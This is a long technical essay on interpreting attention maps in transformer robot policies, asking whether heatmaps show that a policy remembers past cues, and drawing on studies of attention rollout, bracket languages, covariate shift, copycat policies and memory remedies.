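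In a transformer policy, information can also reach the action by routes that the 2019 models lacked. Those models had one attention layer, so everything the final layer received went through the plotted weights. In a policy with eight heads, if altering one head leaves the action unchanged, that may only mean that another head supplies the same information.

### Adding the value vectors

Several measures add something that raw weights leave out. The simplest value-weighted contribution is the length of A_ij v_j, which was 0.08 for the sign and 0.4 for the doors. This ignores the directions of the vectors, so Cunningham and Cirone propose measuring each contribution along the direction of the output:

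$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij}v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here v_j is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix, which converts it to the form passed to the rest of the network. These contribution weights sum to 1 within a head but can be negative. If the sign's and doors' vectors are perpendicular, the contribution weights are 0.04 for the sign and 0.96 for the doors. If the vectors point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.32, and the contribution weights are −0.25 for the sign and 1.25 for the doors.

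In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these contributions for tokens after the first, and 8% for the first token. Cunningham and Cirone also tested contribution weights by erasing the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens in four language models. Contribution weights were better than attention or value length at identifying both the tokens whose loss hurt predictions and those the model could do without. The researchers excluded sinks from this test because erasing them did disproportionate damage.

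The measure is seriously limited as a memory check because it counts a constant contribution as much as one that varies with the cue. In the corridor, it attributes 96% of the output to the doors, even though the doors can't determine which colour to choose. It also covers only the output of one attention layer, and later layers may not use a large contribution or may depend on a small one.

### Following attention across layers

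Attention rollout, the half-attention, half-copying calculation that Lin and colleagues used for their Pac-Man network, addresses the mixing between layers. Suppose that in the first layer, step 4 puts 0.9 of its attention on the sign and 0.1 on itself, while step 5 attends only to itself. In the second layer, step 5 puts 0.9 on step 4 and 0.1 on itself. The entry for step 5 and the sign is then

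$$\tfrac14\,(0.9\times 0.9 + 0 + 0 + 0) \approx 0.20$$

Step 4 gets 0.25 and step 5 gets 0.55. Attention rollout therefore finds a route to the sign even though neither map has a bright cell in row 5, column 1.

However, the actual split between attention and copying depends on the vectors and need not be equal. Attention rollout also leaves out value vectors and usually averages the heads in each layer. Its entries can't be negative, so it can't represent a sink whose contribution opposes those of other tokens.

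Attention rollout can even make sinks look more important. The first position can attend only to itself, so any weight that rollout assigns to it stays there. If every later position puts 0.7 of its attention on the first in each of four layers, rollout gives the first position 1 − 0.65⁴, or 0.82. On Hallway, that would look like stronger evidence of recall, whether or not the value vector carried any information.

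### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients bring in the effect on the action. One simple version multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which an action score z changes with that weight:

$$G_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; v_j\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial o_i}$$

The second form follows because the weight affects the score only through the head's output. This form includes the value vector's length and direction, and its last factor describes how the rest of the network responds to the head's output.

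For the corridor, a suitable z is the red door's score minus the blue door's. Suppose this difference rises by 1 for each unit of output in the direction of the red sign's value vector, and doesn't respond to the doors' vector, which is perpendicular to it. The measures then disagree about the same head:

| Measure | Sign | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Length of contribution | 0.08 | 0.40 |
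| Contribution weight | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.08 | 0 |

Only the last row shows which moment matters to the choice between the red and blue doors, and only because z compares the two. A score for "walk through a door" could rank the moments in the opposite order.

Serrano and Smith's removal experiments support multiplying attention by gradient. Removing items in order of this product often changed a decision with slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone, and both methods usually needed far fewer removals than ranking by attention alone.

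In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) used gradient-weighted attention to stop robots before they failed. Each time one of four robot policies chose its actions, they computed an attention map over the camera image and added up the weights on each object. They grouped these totals into four shares, for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the remaining objects and the gripper. A monitor compared how the shares changed over time with how they changed in a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stopped the robot if the difference stayed too large for three seconds.

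In tests with reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failing episodes, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. Median stopping times were 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode. So the maps can help detect a failing episode, but the results don't establish that attention caused the failures. A robot that reaches for the wrong object also changes what its camera sees, and its attention may change in response.

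Darwish and colleagues also applied the same monitoring method to the robots' actions alone:

| Policy | Failures stopped using attention | Failures stopped using actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 87% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87% | 80% |
| UniVLA | 96% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Attention clearly helped only on OpenVLA. On OpenVLA-OFT, the difference was one episode out of 15. The comparison did not include a version with raw attention weights, so the benefit of the gradients is unknown. In most of the undetected failures, the policy appeared to attend to the right object but physically missed it.

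OGAM's columns are image patches. A memory check would need columns for past steps, and above the first layer each column would still mix information from several moments. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes to the weights. If two heads both carry the sign's colour and either is enough, the action score may barely respond to a small change in one. Both heads could then get values near zero, even though disabling both would make the policy guess. Detecting this requires intervening on the heads.

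## Does a missing pattern mean that the memory was not learned?

A policy can remember the cue even if no head has a bright cell where the researcher expects one. The behavioural cloning loss depends only on the action, so the policy can learn any route that carries the cue to the decision step, including routes whose heatmaps look nothing like the expert matrix.

### Other places to keep a memory

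The simplest alternative explanation is that the pattern is in another head. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with all their matrices leaves the network's output unchanged. The pattern can also be in a different layer. Yue and colleagues' memory loss worked equally well on a middle-layer head and a first-layer head, and the partial pattern in their vanilla transformer was in the second layer.

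Retrieval can also be split across several heads. On Mortar Mayhem, one head could look up the first five commands and another the last five, and each would match only half of the expert matrix. In the corridor, several heads can even retrieve the same cue together. Suppose five heads in one layer all spread their attention evenly at step 5. Each puts 0.20 on the sign, so none of their maps has a cell above its baseline. But if all five write the sign's colour in the same direction, their contributions add up to 1.0 times the sign's value vector, more than the 0.83 from the single sharp head in the earlier example.

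The memory may also be stored outside the network, in the policy's position. Suppose the expert in the corridor moves to the left wall after a red sign and to the right wall after a blue one, and the policy copies this. At step 5, the view of the doors shows which side the policy is on, so it no longer needs the sign. It needed the sign only at step 2, and the cell for that lookup (row 2, column 1) is in the corner of the map that is always bright.

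*Learning Policies with External Memory* uses this idea deliberately. Its agent can set a few bits that appear in its next observation. With enough bits, a policy that sees only the current observation can behave optimally in a partially observable task. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study the case where this happens unintentionally. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as footprints guarantee that someone walked past. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by one observation without losing any information about the next observation.

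In their experiments, agents that saw only their current surroundings learned to find a goal in a grid. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path drawn on the floor earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. A fading trail left by the agent's own movement also helped. These results concern how large a network must be to learn a route, and the task has no cue to recall, so they support the corridor example only indirectly.

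### A cue that travels in two hops

In a network with at least two layers, an intermediate step can relay the cue. Suppose a first-layer head copies the sign's colour from step 1 to step 3, and a second-layer head fetches it from step 3 at the doors. These are the rows that matter:

| Layer and attending step | Step 1 (cue) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (doors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, step 3 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
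| Layer 1, step 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.92** |
| Layer 2, step 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.92** | 0.02 | 0.02 |

To track the sign's colour, suppose one entry of each vector is +1 for a red sign, −1 for a blue sign and 0 for every other observation. Suppose also that both heads copy this entry unchanged. After the first layer, the entry at step 3 is 0.90 for a red sign. The second-layer head multiplies this by 0.92, so 0.83 reaches step 5, about as much as with direct attention.

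But the cell at row 5, column 1 is 0.02 in both layers, well below its baseline of 0.20. Someone checking the heatmaps against the pair (1, 5) would conclude that neither head retrieves the sign. Blocking step 5 from attending to step 1 in both layers wouldn't reveal the route either, because the softmax would redistribute the freed weight and the signal at the doors would still be about 0.85.

Someone who looks at both full maps could find the two bright cells and connect them. Attention rollout would also show the route. The route is harder to trace by eye when the information is spread thinly across many intermediate steps.

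Such relays complicate experiments on large models. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model an image and a question about it, then blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the question in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8%. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the drop was only partial because the tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question and could pass on its content.

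When the question came before the image, blocking the question made no difference, while blocking the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. The paper concludes that, with this order, the model computes its answer from the image, not the question. However, its other measurements show that a question placed first changes what the image tokens encode. The image tokens might therefore carry information from the question, in which case blocking the image would block that information too.

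### Many attention patterns can match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that a network can work without showing the expected pattern. The "myopic" methods in the title are those that examine one component at a time, such as a single head's map. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a Dyck language, a set of bracket sequences in which every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They also limited how deeply the brackets could nest.

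This is a memory task because a closing bracket must match the last bracket that is still open, which may be many positions back. One would naturally expect the head to attend to that bracket. Earlier researchers had found heads that did so, and others had built a transformer by hand that works this way.

Wen and colleagues prove that the expected pattern is one solution among many. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Under some further conditions, it can predict perfectly at every length if and only if the second layer's attention satisfies a balance condition:

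$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\, (e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

Here e_open and e_close are the first-layer outputs for a matching pair of brackets, q and q′ are any two closing brackets, and W_K and W_Q are the key and query matrices. In words, the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same no matter which closing bracket attends to them. The value vectors can then compensate for that difference so that the pair's contributions cancel.

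The pair has to cancel because closed brackets are irrelevant to what comes next. If each pair left even a small remainder, inserting enough copies of the pair would make the remainders add up until they outweighed everything else, and the network could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

The condition does not specify whether the head attends to the open bracket, and perfectly even attention satisfies it. In the sequence "[()", for example, the value vectors of "[", "(" and ")" could be a, b and −b. Even attention adds the three vectors equally, so b and −b cancel and only a multiple of a remains. Later layers can use this to identify "]" as the right closing bracket. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with their attention fixed to be even, and these predicted more than 99% of closing brackets correctly.

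The theorem covers only two-layer networks with a squared-error loss and a simplified normalisation step, and the proof that balance is sufficient uses a six-layer feedforward network after the attention. A second theorem drops the requirement that the network be perfect. If a network trained on sequences of length N has a low enough loss, each matched pair's leftover contribution can be at most a small fraction of the total, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Wen and colleagues argue that less restricted networks can only have more solutions, which is true of the solutions that exist but doesn't establish which ones training finds.

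### How much the learned patterns varied

Researchers trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on sequences of two types of bracket. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention maps did not show the expected pattern. The maps also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding.

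The variation between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding cells. The table gives the average over 40 random initialisations on one bracket sequence.

| Network | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention weights | 2.85 |

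The attention maps of two standard networks that solve the task thus differed almost as much as two random maps. But most of this variation disappeared in the restricted networks that the theorem describes. So even when many solutions exist, training may not reach many of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the restricted architecture pushes training towards similar solutions.

Variation between attention maps can exceed the random baseline. Random attention weights are mostly fairly close to even, so two random maps resemble each other, whereas two sharp heads that attend to different positions differ by 2 in every row. In another experiment, with three-layer networks and a baseline of 3.33, the average variation was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.1 in the second and 24.1 in the third. The first layer was consistent because its attention was nearly even every time.

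Even the networks with high accuracy did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues then put a block of completely matched brackets in front of a sequence during training and added a loss penalty for any change in the network's predictions for the original part. This brought the attention closer to balance and raised accuracy on long sequences. Without the penalty, less balanced networks tended to do worse on long sequences, but this relationship disappeared when the test included sequences with brackets still open. Unlike Yue and colleagues' memory loss, the penalty applies to the network's predictions and doesn't specify where any head should attend.

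The study used artificial sequences and mostly single-head networks, none of which was a policy, but the cancelling trick suggests how a transformer could solve Mortar Mayhem with attention spread evenly over all steps. If the network stored each command in a direction specific to that command and its place in the list, the average of all steps would contain all ten commands, and a later layer could pick out the one that is due. Five options for each of ten places need 50 directions, which would fit in the 512-entry vectors of Yue and colleagues' network. Such a policy would fail the heatmap check even though it remembered every command, but nobody has shown that a trained network works this way.

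### When a pattern derived in advance did appear

Patterns predicted by theory do sometimes appear. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied machines that change state with each input. One task is a walk along a line with a wall at each end, where a move into a wall has no effect. The network receives a list of left and right moves and must give the position after each one.

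A person would probably solve this by updating the position after every move. An expert matrix based on that method would mark the previous step in every row, giving a bright line just below the diagonal. But information passes through a transformer's layers only once, so updating the position a hundred times in sequence would take about a hundred layers.

Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough. The first uses even attention to compute a running total of the moves as if there were no walls. The second finds the last moment when the walker was at a wall. The position is then the position of that wall plus the change in the total since. In a walk that starts at 0 with walls at 0 and 3, it works like this:

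| After move | 1 (right) | 2 (right) | 3 (right) | 4 (right) | 5 (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total without walls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Actual position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The walker was last at a wall after move 4, at position 3. Move 5 lowered the total by 1, so the walker is now at position 2. Nothing that happened before it reached the wall affects this calculation.

The maps of a trained four-layer network resembled this construction. A first-layer head spread its attention evenly, and some last-layer heads attended to the most recent visit to a wall and put no weight on anything earlier. The accuracies also fit the construction. With nine positions, the best of 20 one-layer networks reached 92.2%, and the best two-layer network reached 100%.

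This match is stronger evidence than most because the construction is a complete solution, so we already knew how attending to the last wall would produce the right answer. A head is also unlikely to fit such an unusual prediction by accident, especially since the walls appear at different times in each sequence. The even attention in the first layer is much weaker evidence because untrained heads also attend evenly.

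Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks implement the construction exactly. They call the maps a preliminary exploration and highlight the heads that fit best. They didn't disable those heads to see whether the answers changed.

Their study also shows that an expected pattern can be missing because the expectation was wrong. A network with perfect accuracy would have failed a check for the bright line expected from the step-by-step method. The unexpected solution may still generalize poorly. In a related task, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, transformers lost accuracy when the sequences were longer than in training or had a different proportion of ones, while a recurrent network kept perfect accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the transformers count the ones first and then fail on totals they have rarely seen.

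### Do retrained networks reach the same patterns?

Recent studies of language models have found that retraining changes some heads much more than others. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 26 designs, each up to 50 times from different starting weights. For each head in one model, they found the head with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of every other model, then averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell as the prompts got longer, which is a concern for memory tasks with long episodes.

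Even unrelated heads would score above zero, because the measure picks the best match from several heads and any two causal maps share a bright corner. A similarity of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the pattern carries over. Bali and colleagues also found that the vectors passed between layers were more consistent than the heads. That would make sense if different attention patterns can produce the same information, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different similarity measures.

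Weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, made the heads of deeper models considerably more consistent with almost no effect on performance. Yue and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their vanilla runs may have differed more than they would have with it.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked at heads that attend to the previous token. In retrained versions of the same language model, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly a thousand steps, but in different places in the network. By contrast, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four retrained models had strikingly similar large-scale structure, but it measured how parts of each network respond to changes in the data, not where heads attend.

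A memory check therefore involves looking for the pattern in every head of every run. If the first head of the second layer shows it in one run but not in the next, a different head may have learned the mechanism in the second run. Comparing maps only by head number would make this look like a failure to learn.

### What a dark cell does show

A dark cell at row 5, column 1 shows that this head takes little information directly from column 1 when the agent is at the doors. If the cell is dark in every first-layer head, the network isn't making strong direct use of the raw image of the sign at that point. That rules out the mechanism Yue and colleagues' labels describe, at least in its sharp form, but the network could still be using evenly spread attention, a relay or a memory kept in the surroundings.

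The policy's behaviour on trials where the cue is necessary shows whether it remembered anything. In the corridor, a policy without memory picks the correct door half the time. If a policy picks correctly in 65 of 100 episodes, some information about the sign must have reached the decision, however dark the maps are, because guessing would produce a result at least that good less than once in 500 attempts. If it picks correctly in about 50, it isn't using the sign, even if the map has a bright cell exactly where expected. The network could still encode the colour without it affecting the choice. The score should cover only the decision steps.

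Success alone doesn't show that the memory was inside the network. Cherepanov and colleagues distinguish between remembering events inside the context and remembering events before it. If a policy trained with a context too short to include the sign still picks the right door, it must be using something more recent, such as its position or its own past actions. The agent in Mortar Mayhem can't use its position to record the commands, because it can't move while they are on screen. So the vanilla transformers that reached 100% success there must have carried the commands inside the network, whatever their heatmaps looked like.

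## Does a pattern seen on demonstrations hold when the policy acts on its own?

Researchers can draw an attention map for any history they feed into a network, and recorded demonstrations are convenient because they are already labeled. But the attention weights depend on that history. During a rollout, when the policy acts on its own, the policy's actions, including its mistakes, produce the history instead of the expert's. A head that attends to the cue in every demonstration may therefore not attend to it in rollouts.

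*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the general problem, known as covariate shift. A small error takes the policy into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where it is less accurate, so it makes further errors and drifts further away. Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's histories. Over a 100-step demonstration, that is 0.1 errors on average. If its first error in a rollout leaves it lost for the rest of the episode, the expected number of wrong steps is

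$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9$$

which is almost fifty times as many.

Memory can prolong the damage. A policy that receives only the current image is back on familiar ground as soon as the robot is, but one with a context of 100 steps still has the mistake in its input 99 steps later. (This is one reason Shah and colleagues let HALO retrieve only the most relevant entries in its memory.)

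*MOON* (2026) measures how visual history affects four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers restarted each policy from the same position with and without its history. When the policy was on the correct route, clearing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. When the policy had just strayed more than two metres from the route, clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%.

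Most of the harm came from having a long history, regardless of what it contained. At least ten steps after the policy left the route, success was 13.2 percentage points lower with the history than without it. The gap was still 12.5 points when the history came from a different building and 7.7 points when noise replaced every past frame. The content mattered on the route, where a swapped history lowered success for every policy. If attention works similarly, a bright heatmap cell could mark useful recall before a mistake and be irrelevant after one. However, the experiments measured success and actions, not attention.

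### The copycat problem

A policy trained by imitation on observation histories can learn a well-known shortcut, which is to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. If the expert brakes for 50 steps and then drives for 50, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light turns green. When the policy acts on its own, its previous action is always to brake, so it never drives off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when consecutive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its input.

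Held-out demonstrations don't expose the problem, because copying past actions works there too. Wen and colleagues instead compared rollouts with expert episodes. For six simulated robots, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six, and for the humanoid robot the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller. Some imitators trained to make a robot run never started to move.

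An imitator can still copy past actions when they are left out of its input. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), imitators commonly learn to recover those actions from the images. For instance, two successive camera frames show which way the arm is moving.

A copycat policy would probably produce a bright line just below the diagonal of a heatmap. In a network like the one Yue and colleagues trained, which receives past actions as tokens, the line might run through the column of the latest action. But a policy that legitimately uses the last two frames to estimate speed would produce the same line. A copycat's map could also look identical in demonstrations and rollouts, since it copies the previous action in both, though in a demonstration that action comes from an expert who will eventually change course. A second head might attend to the cue while the copied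 action determines what the policy does.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives a recent example of a failure that demonstrations can't reveal. Four kinds of policy learned to pick up a ball with a real robot arm. One, Diffusion Policy, had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose. This couldn't happen in a demonstration, because the demonstrator always moved the arm.

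Diffusion Policy's error is low partly because Cowling scored it over shorter stretches of action than the others. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because they were scored over stretches of equal length. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly the same (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Like the errors, a heatmap drawn only on demonstrations would not reveal this problem, because it would contain no rows from a stuck arm.

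### Memory that fails on the policy's own history

The clearest evidence that a policy can fail to track the past in rollouts comes from Mark and colleagues, who introduced Big Picture Policies. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change every episode. After pressing a 1, it may need to press 1, 2 or 3 next, so it has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. Mark and colleagues trained a classifier, or probe, to predict that number from the policy's internal features. Guessing among the seven possible answers would be right about 14% of the time.

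One experiment compared policies that predict 10 future actions at once with policies that predict 50. In unseen expert episodes, the probe could read the count well from the features of both. In rollouts, its error was 7.2 times as high as in those episodes for the 10-action policies, which brought its accuracy close to chance, and 2.9 times as high for the 50-action policies. A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than one trained to predict 10, even when it executed only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from what it had learned and not just from making fewer decisions.

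The researchers then tried to fix the memory directly by adding a loss that trained the image encoder to predict the correct count, which is the information the task requires. Accuracy rose on unseen expert episodes, but in rollouts it fell from 86% to 18%, barely above chance, and success fell from 56% to 19%.

Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-expert demonstrations contain only a small fraction of them. The added loss rewards any feature that gives the right count in those demonstrations. One such feature might be how the demonstrators typically moved towards the fifth button, which would be useless once the robot approaches it differently.

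Two details weaken the result somewhat. "Success" here is the share of the seven buttons pressed correctly, and four of the seven digits are 1. A robot that always pressed 1 would score 57%, so the original policy's 56% is not in itself evidence of memory. Also, if the researchers probed each policy on its own rollouts, as their wording suggests, the second policy's worse behaviour would have produced more unusual histories for the probe. The fall from 86% to 18% may then be partly a result of the failures as well as a cause of them. Testing both policies on the same set of rollouts would separate these two possibilities.

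These probes test whether information is present in the features, whereas a heatmap shows where a head attends. By analogy, though, a head could rely on regular timing to find the latest button press in every demonstration, then attend to the wrong frame when the robot hesitates. Or the head could still attend to the right frame, but later layers could process it incorrectly because the view is unfamiliar. Only the first failure would change the heatmap, and Mark and colleagues' results don't show which is more common.

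### Why might supervision have worked in grid worlds?

In the grid worlds that Yue and colleagues used, an added loss about the past raised success to nearly 100% on several tasks. Success was measured on rollouts, so the benefit held when the policy acted on its own. Nobody has tested why the two results differ, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The policies in grid worlds rarely left the expert's path. In Mortar Mayhem, the first mistake ends the episode, so the agent never has to act on a history that contains a failed command. The timetable is also fixed, so a head that finds commands by step number works as well in a rollout as on demonstrations. A robot entering a password affects its own timing, so it can't rely on a fixed timetable.

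Good coverage was also easier for Yue and colleagues to get, because they used hand-written programs as experts and 4,000 or 5,000 demonstrations on the tasks where supervision worked best. Mark and colleagues had 600 demonstrations from two people for the password task. On a real-world mug-swapping task, their ordinary policy with a full history caught up with Big Picture Policies when they gave it enough demonstrations, which supports the coverage explanation.

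A third possibility is that the type of label matters. A memory dependency pair specifies where to look, but the count specifies only the answer, which the network can reach through many shortcuts. The memory loss also constrains the attention of just one head, while the count loss acts on the image encoder, which the whole policy depends on.

In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the third explanation. They trained an encoder to compress the history into one token per step, and a decoder had to reconstruct the important image patches from that token. Vision-language models chose those patches in advance by marking when an event happened and where it was in the image. A separate policy received only recent tokens and the robot's joint readings. It succeeded in 91.5% of episodes on average over three simulated tasks and one real one, including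 a task where the robot counts cubes that vanish into a bowl.

An added loss about the past can therefore help robots outside grid worlds, at least when the labels specify moments and places. But programs generated the simulated demonstrations, as they did in the grid worlds, so the benefit could come from the experts' consistency. A direct test would be to train the password policy with memory dependency pairs on the same 600 demonstrations and see whether its success in rollouts rises or falls.

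### Remedies

Big Picture Policies reduces the variety of histories the policy receives. A vision-language model detects key events, such as a drawer opening, and the policy receives only the images from those moments and the current image. Two episodes with different numbers of failed grasps can then give the policy nearly the same input. With this method, the probe's accuracy did not drop on rollouts in Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks.

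Past-Token Prediction keeps the full history but changes what the policy has to predict. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, first checked whether modern policies are copycats, using the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{error when predicting the expert's next action from its last}}{\text{error when predicting the policy's next action from its last}}$$

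with the second error measured on rollouts. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. Policies that output a single best action were above 1, but diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were far below it. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use the past too little. The ratio doesn't quite establish that, because random variation in the sampled actions would also make them harder to predict.

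Their remedy is to have the policy predict its past actions along with its future ones. This brought the ratio close to the expert's and raised average success on four real tasks to 70%, compared with 15% for policies without a history. As it runs, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and use the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. Going from one candidate to five added about 5 percentage points on three difficult simulated tasks.

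Mark and colleagues got more mixed results when they tried the method on their own real-robot tasks:

| Task | Current image only (%) | Full history (%) | Past-Token Prediction (%) | Big Picture Policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
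| Sort and restack a puzzle (share completed) | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Their explanation is that past actions don't always reveal what happened. An arm moves away from the bowl the same way whether or not it has picked up any marshmallows. In simulation, the probe's accuracy also fell sharply on rollouts with Past-Token Prediction. The method did not do the damage that the count loss did, perhaps because its signal is weaker. It does complicate reading heatmaps, because a head may attend to an old step only to reconstruct the action taken there. A memory check should therefore use the rows that predict future actions.

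PRISM, a policy by Shah, Jenamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks*, filters what attention retrieves. A small network computes a gate g(x) from the current input, with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the attention output z, and multiplies the two:

$$\tilde z = g(x)\odot z$$

Removing the gate lowered success by 16 percentage points. Adding dummy tokens as attention sinks didn't help. On four simulated tasks, PRISM averaged 41% and Past-Token Prediction averaged 28%, though the two tied on the task of fetching a fruit seen earlier.

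The gate acts after the softmax, so the heatmap doesn't show it. If the corridor head put 0.83 of its attention on the sign and every gate value were 0.05, only about 0.04 times the sign's value vector would get through. Shah and colleagues plot the gate separately and find that it opens most when the robot turns a stove on or off. They report that this trend is consistent across successful episodes but don't describe failed ones, so the gate may also open at these moments in episodes where the robot gets the timing wrong.

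Workspace Models also did better than a policy that received selected key frames, which averaged 66.8%. Dashora and colleagues sorted the failures in simulation into memory errors, such as opening the wrong drawer, and control errors, such as missing the handle. On the drawer task, all the key-frame policy's failures were control errors. Its recall could have been perfect each time, so a heatmap check that treated all failures alike would have found no link between recall and success.

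They also found that randomly shifting the key-frame times by a moderate amount during training improved success compared with using the exact times, while larger shifts reduced it. The improvement is further evidence for the coverage explanation, since the shifts expose the policy to a wider range of histories.

### Scoring maps on rollouts

A memory check should therefore use the policy's own episodes. The expert matrix must come from the events in each rollout, because the policy may reach the cue or the decision at a different step than the expert did. In simulation, the program that labels the demonstrations can often label the rollouts too. Comparing the same head's scores on demonstrations and rollouts then shows whether the pattern holds. If the score drops, the head no longer retrieves the expected moment. If the score stays high but the policy fails, the failure has another cause,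 perhaps how the network uses what it retrieves or the robot's control.

The rollout scores should be split into successes and failures. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Model Already Knows* for a head in π0.5 that attends to the object the robot is about to pick up. They chose the head using four episodes from one set of tasks, then recorded it in 44 successful and 36 failed episodes from another set. The head's attention to the target early in the episode distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time.

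A related score, which adjusts for the object's size in the image, gave 0.89 for the target. For the place where the object would go later, it gave 0.55, which is close to chance. The result was therefore specific to the relevant object. Over whole episodes, the size-adjusted score for the target gave only 0.70. That is a good reason to score the steps before the outcome is visible, since a robot sees different images after it drops an object.

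Park and colleagues studied attention to the current image, not to the past, and describe it as a correlate of success. A cluttered scene might explain the correlation by both scattering attention and making the grasp harder. Comparing policies on identical input is a partial safeguard. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) does this for two grocery-packing policies. On the same camera frame, the policy trained on standard demonstrations attends diffusely or to the wrong item, while the one trained on different data attends to the item named in the instruction. However, the frames are selected examples, and comparing policies on a shared frame can't show how each one attends to the history its own actions produce.

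Attention maps and success rates should also come from the same episodes. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), researchers trained robot policies to cope with a failed camera and measured their attention on a fixed set of inputs, not on the rollouts used to measure success. They note that such measurements can't establish that the changes in attention caused the recovery. Adjusting another policy's attention to match the trained policy's proportions restored little of the lost success.

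Some policies have too few failures or too few successes to compare the two. The Mortar Mayhem policies trained with the memory loss fail in about 2 of every 1,000 episodes, while the failed vanilla runs hardly ever succeed. Pooling episodes from both groups would mix differences between networks with differences between successful and failed episodes. A single network might produce enough successes and failures on a harder version of the task, with commands at irregular intervals. Failed episodes would still end early and contain mostly the first few commands, so the scores should be compared command by command.

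## Which tests show that a policy relies on the remembered event?

Attention scores from rollouts only show a correlation, even when researchers separate successful rollouts from failed ones. To test whether a policy relies on the remembered event, researchers have to intervene and check whether the action changes as a result. Changing the input can show that the policy uses the cue, but researchers have to change something inside the network to show that it does so through a particular head.

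### Swapping the cue

The cue swap replaces the red sign in the history with a blue one. It works regardless of how information about the colour passes through the network, so it should come before any analysis of attention heads.

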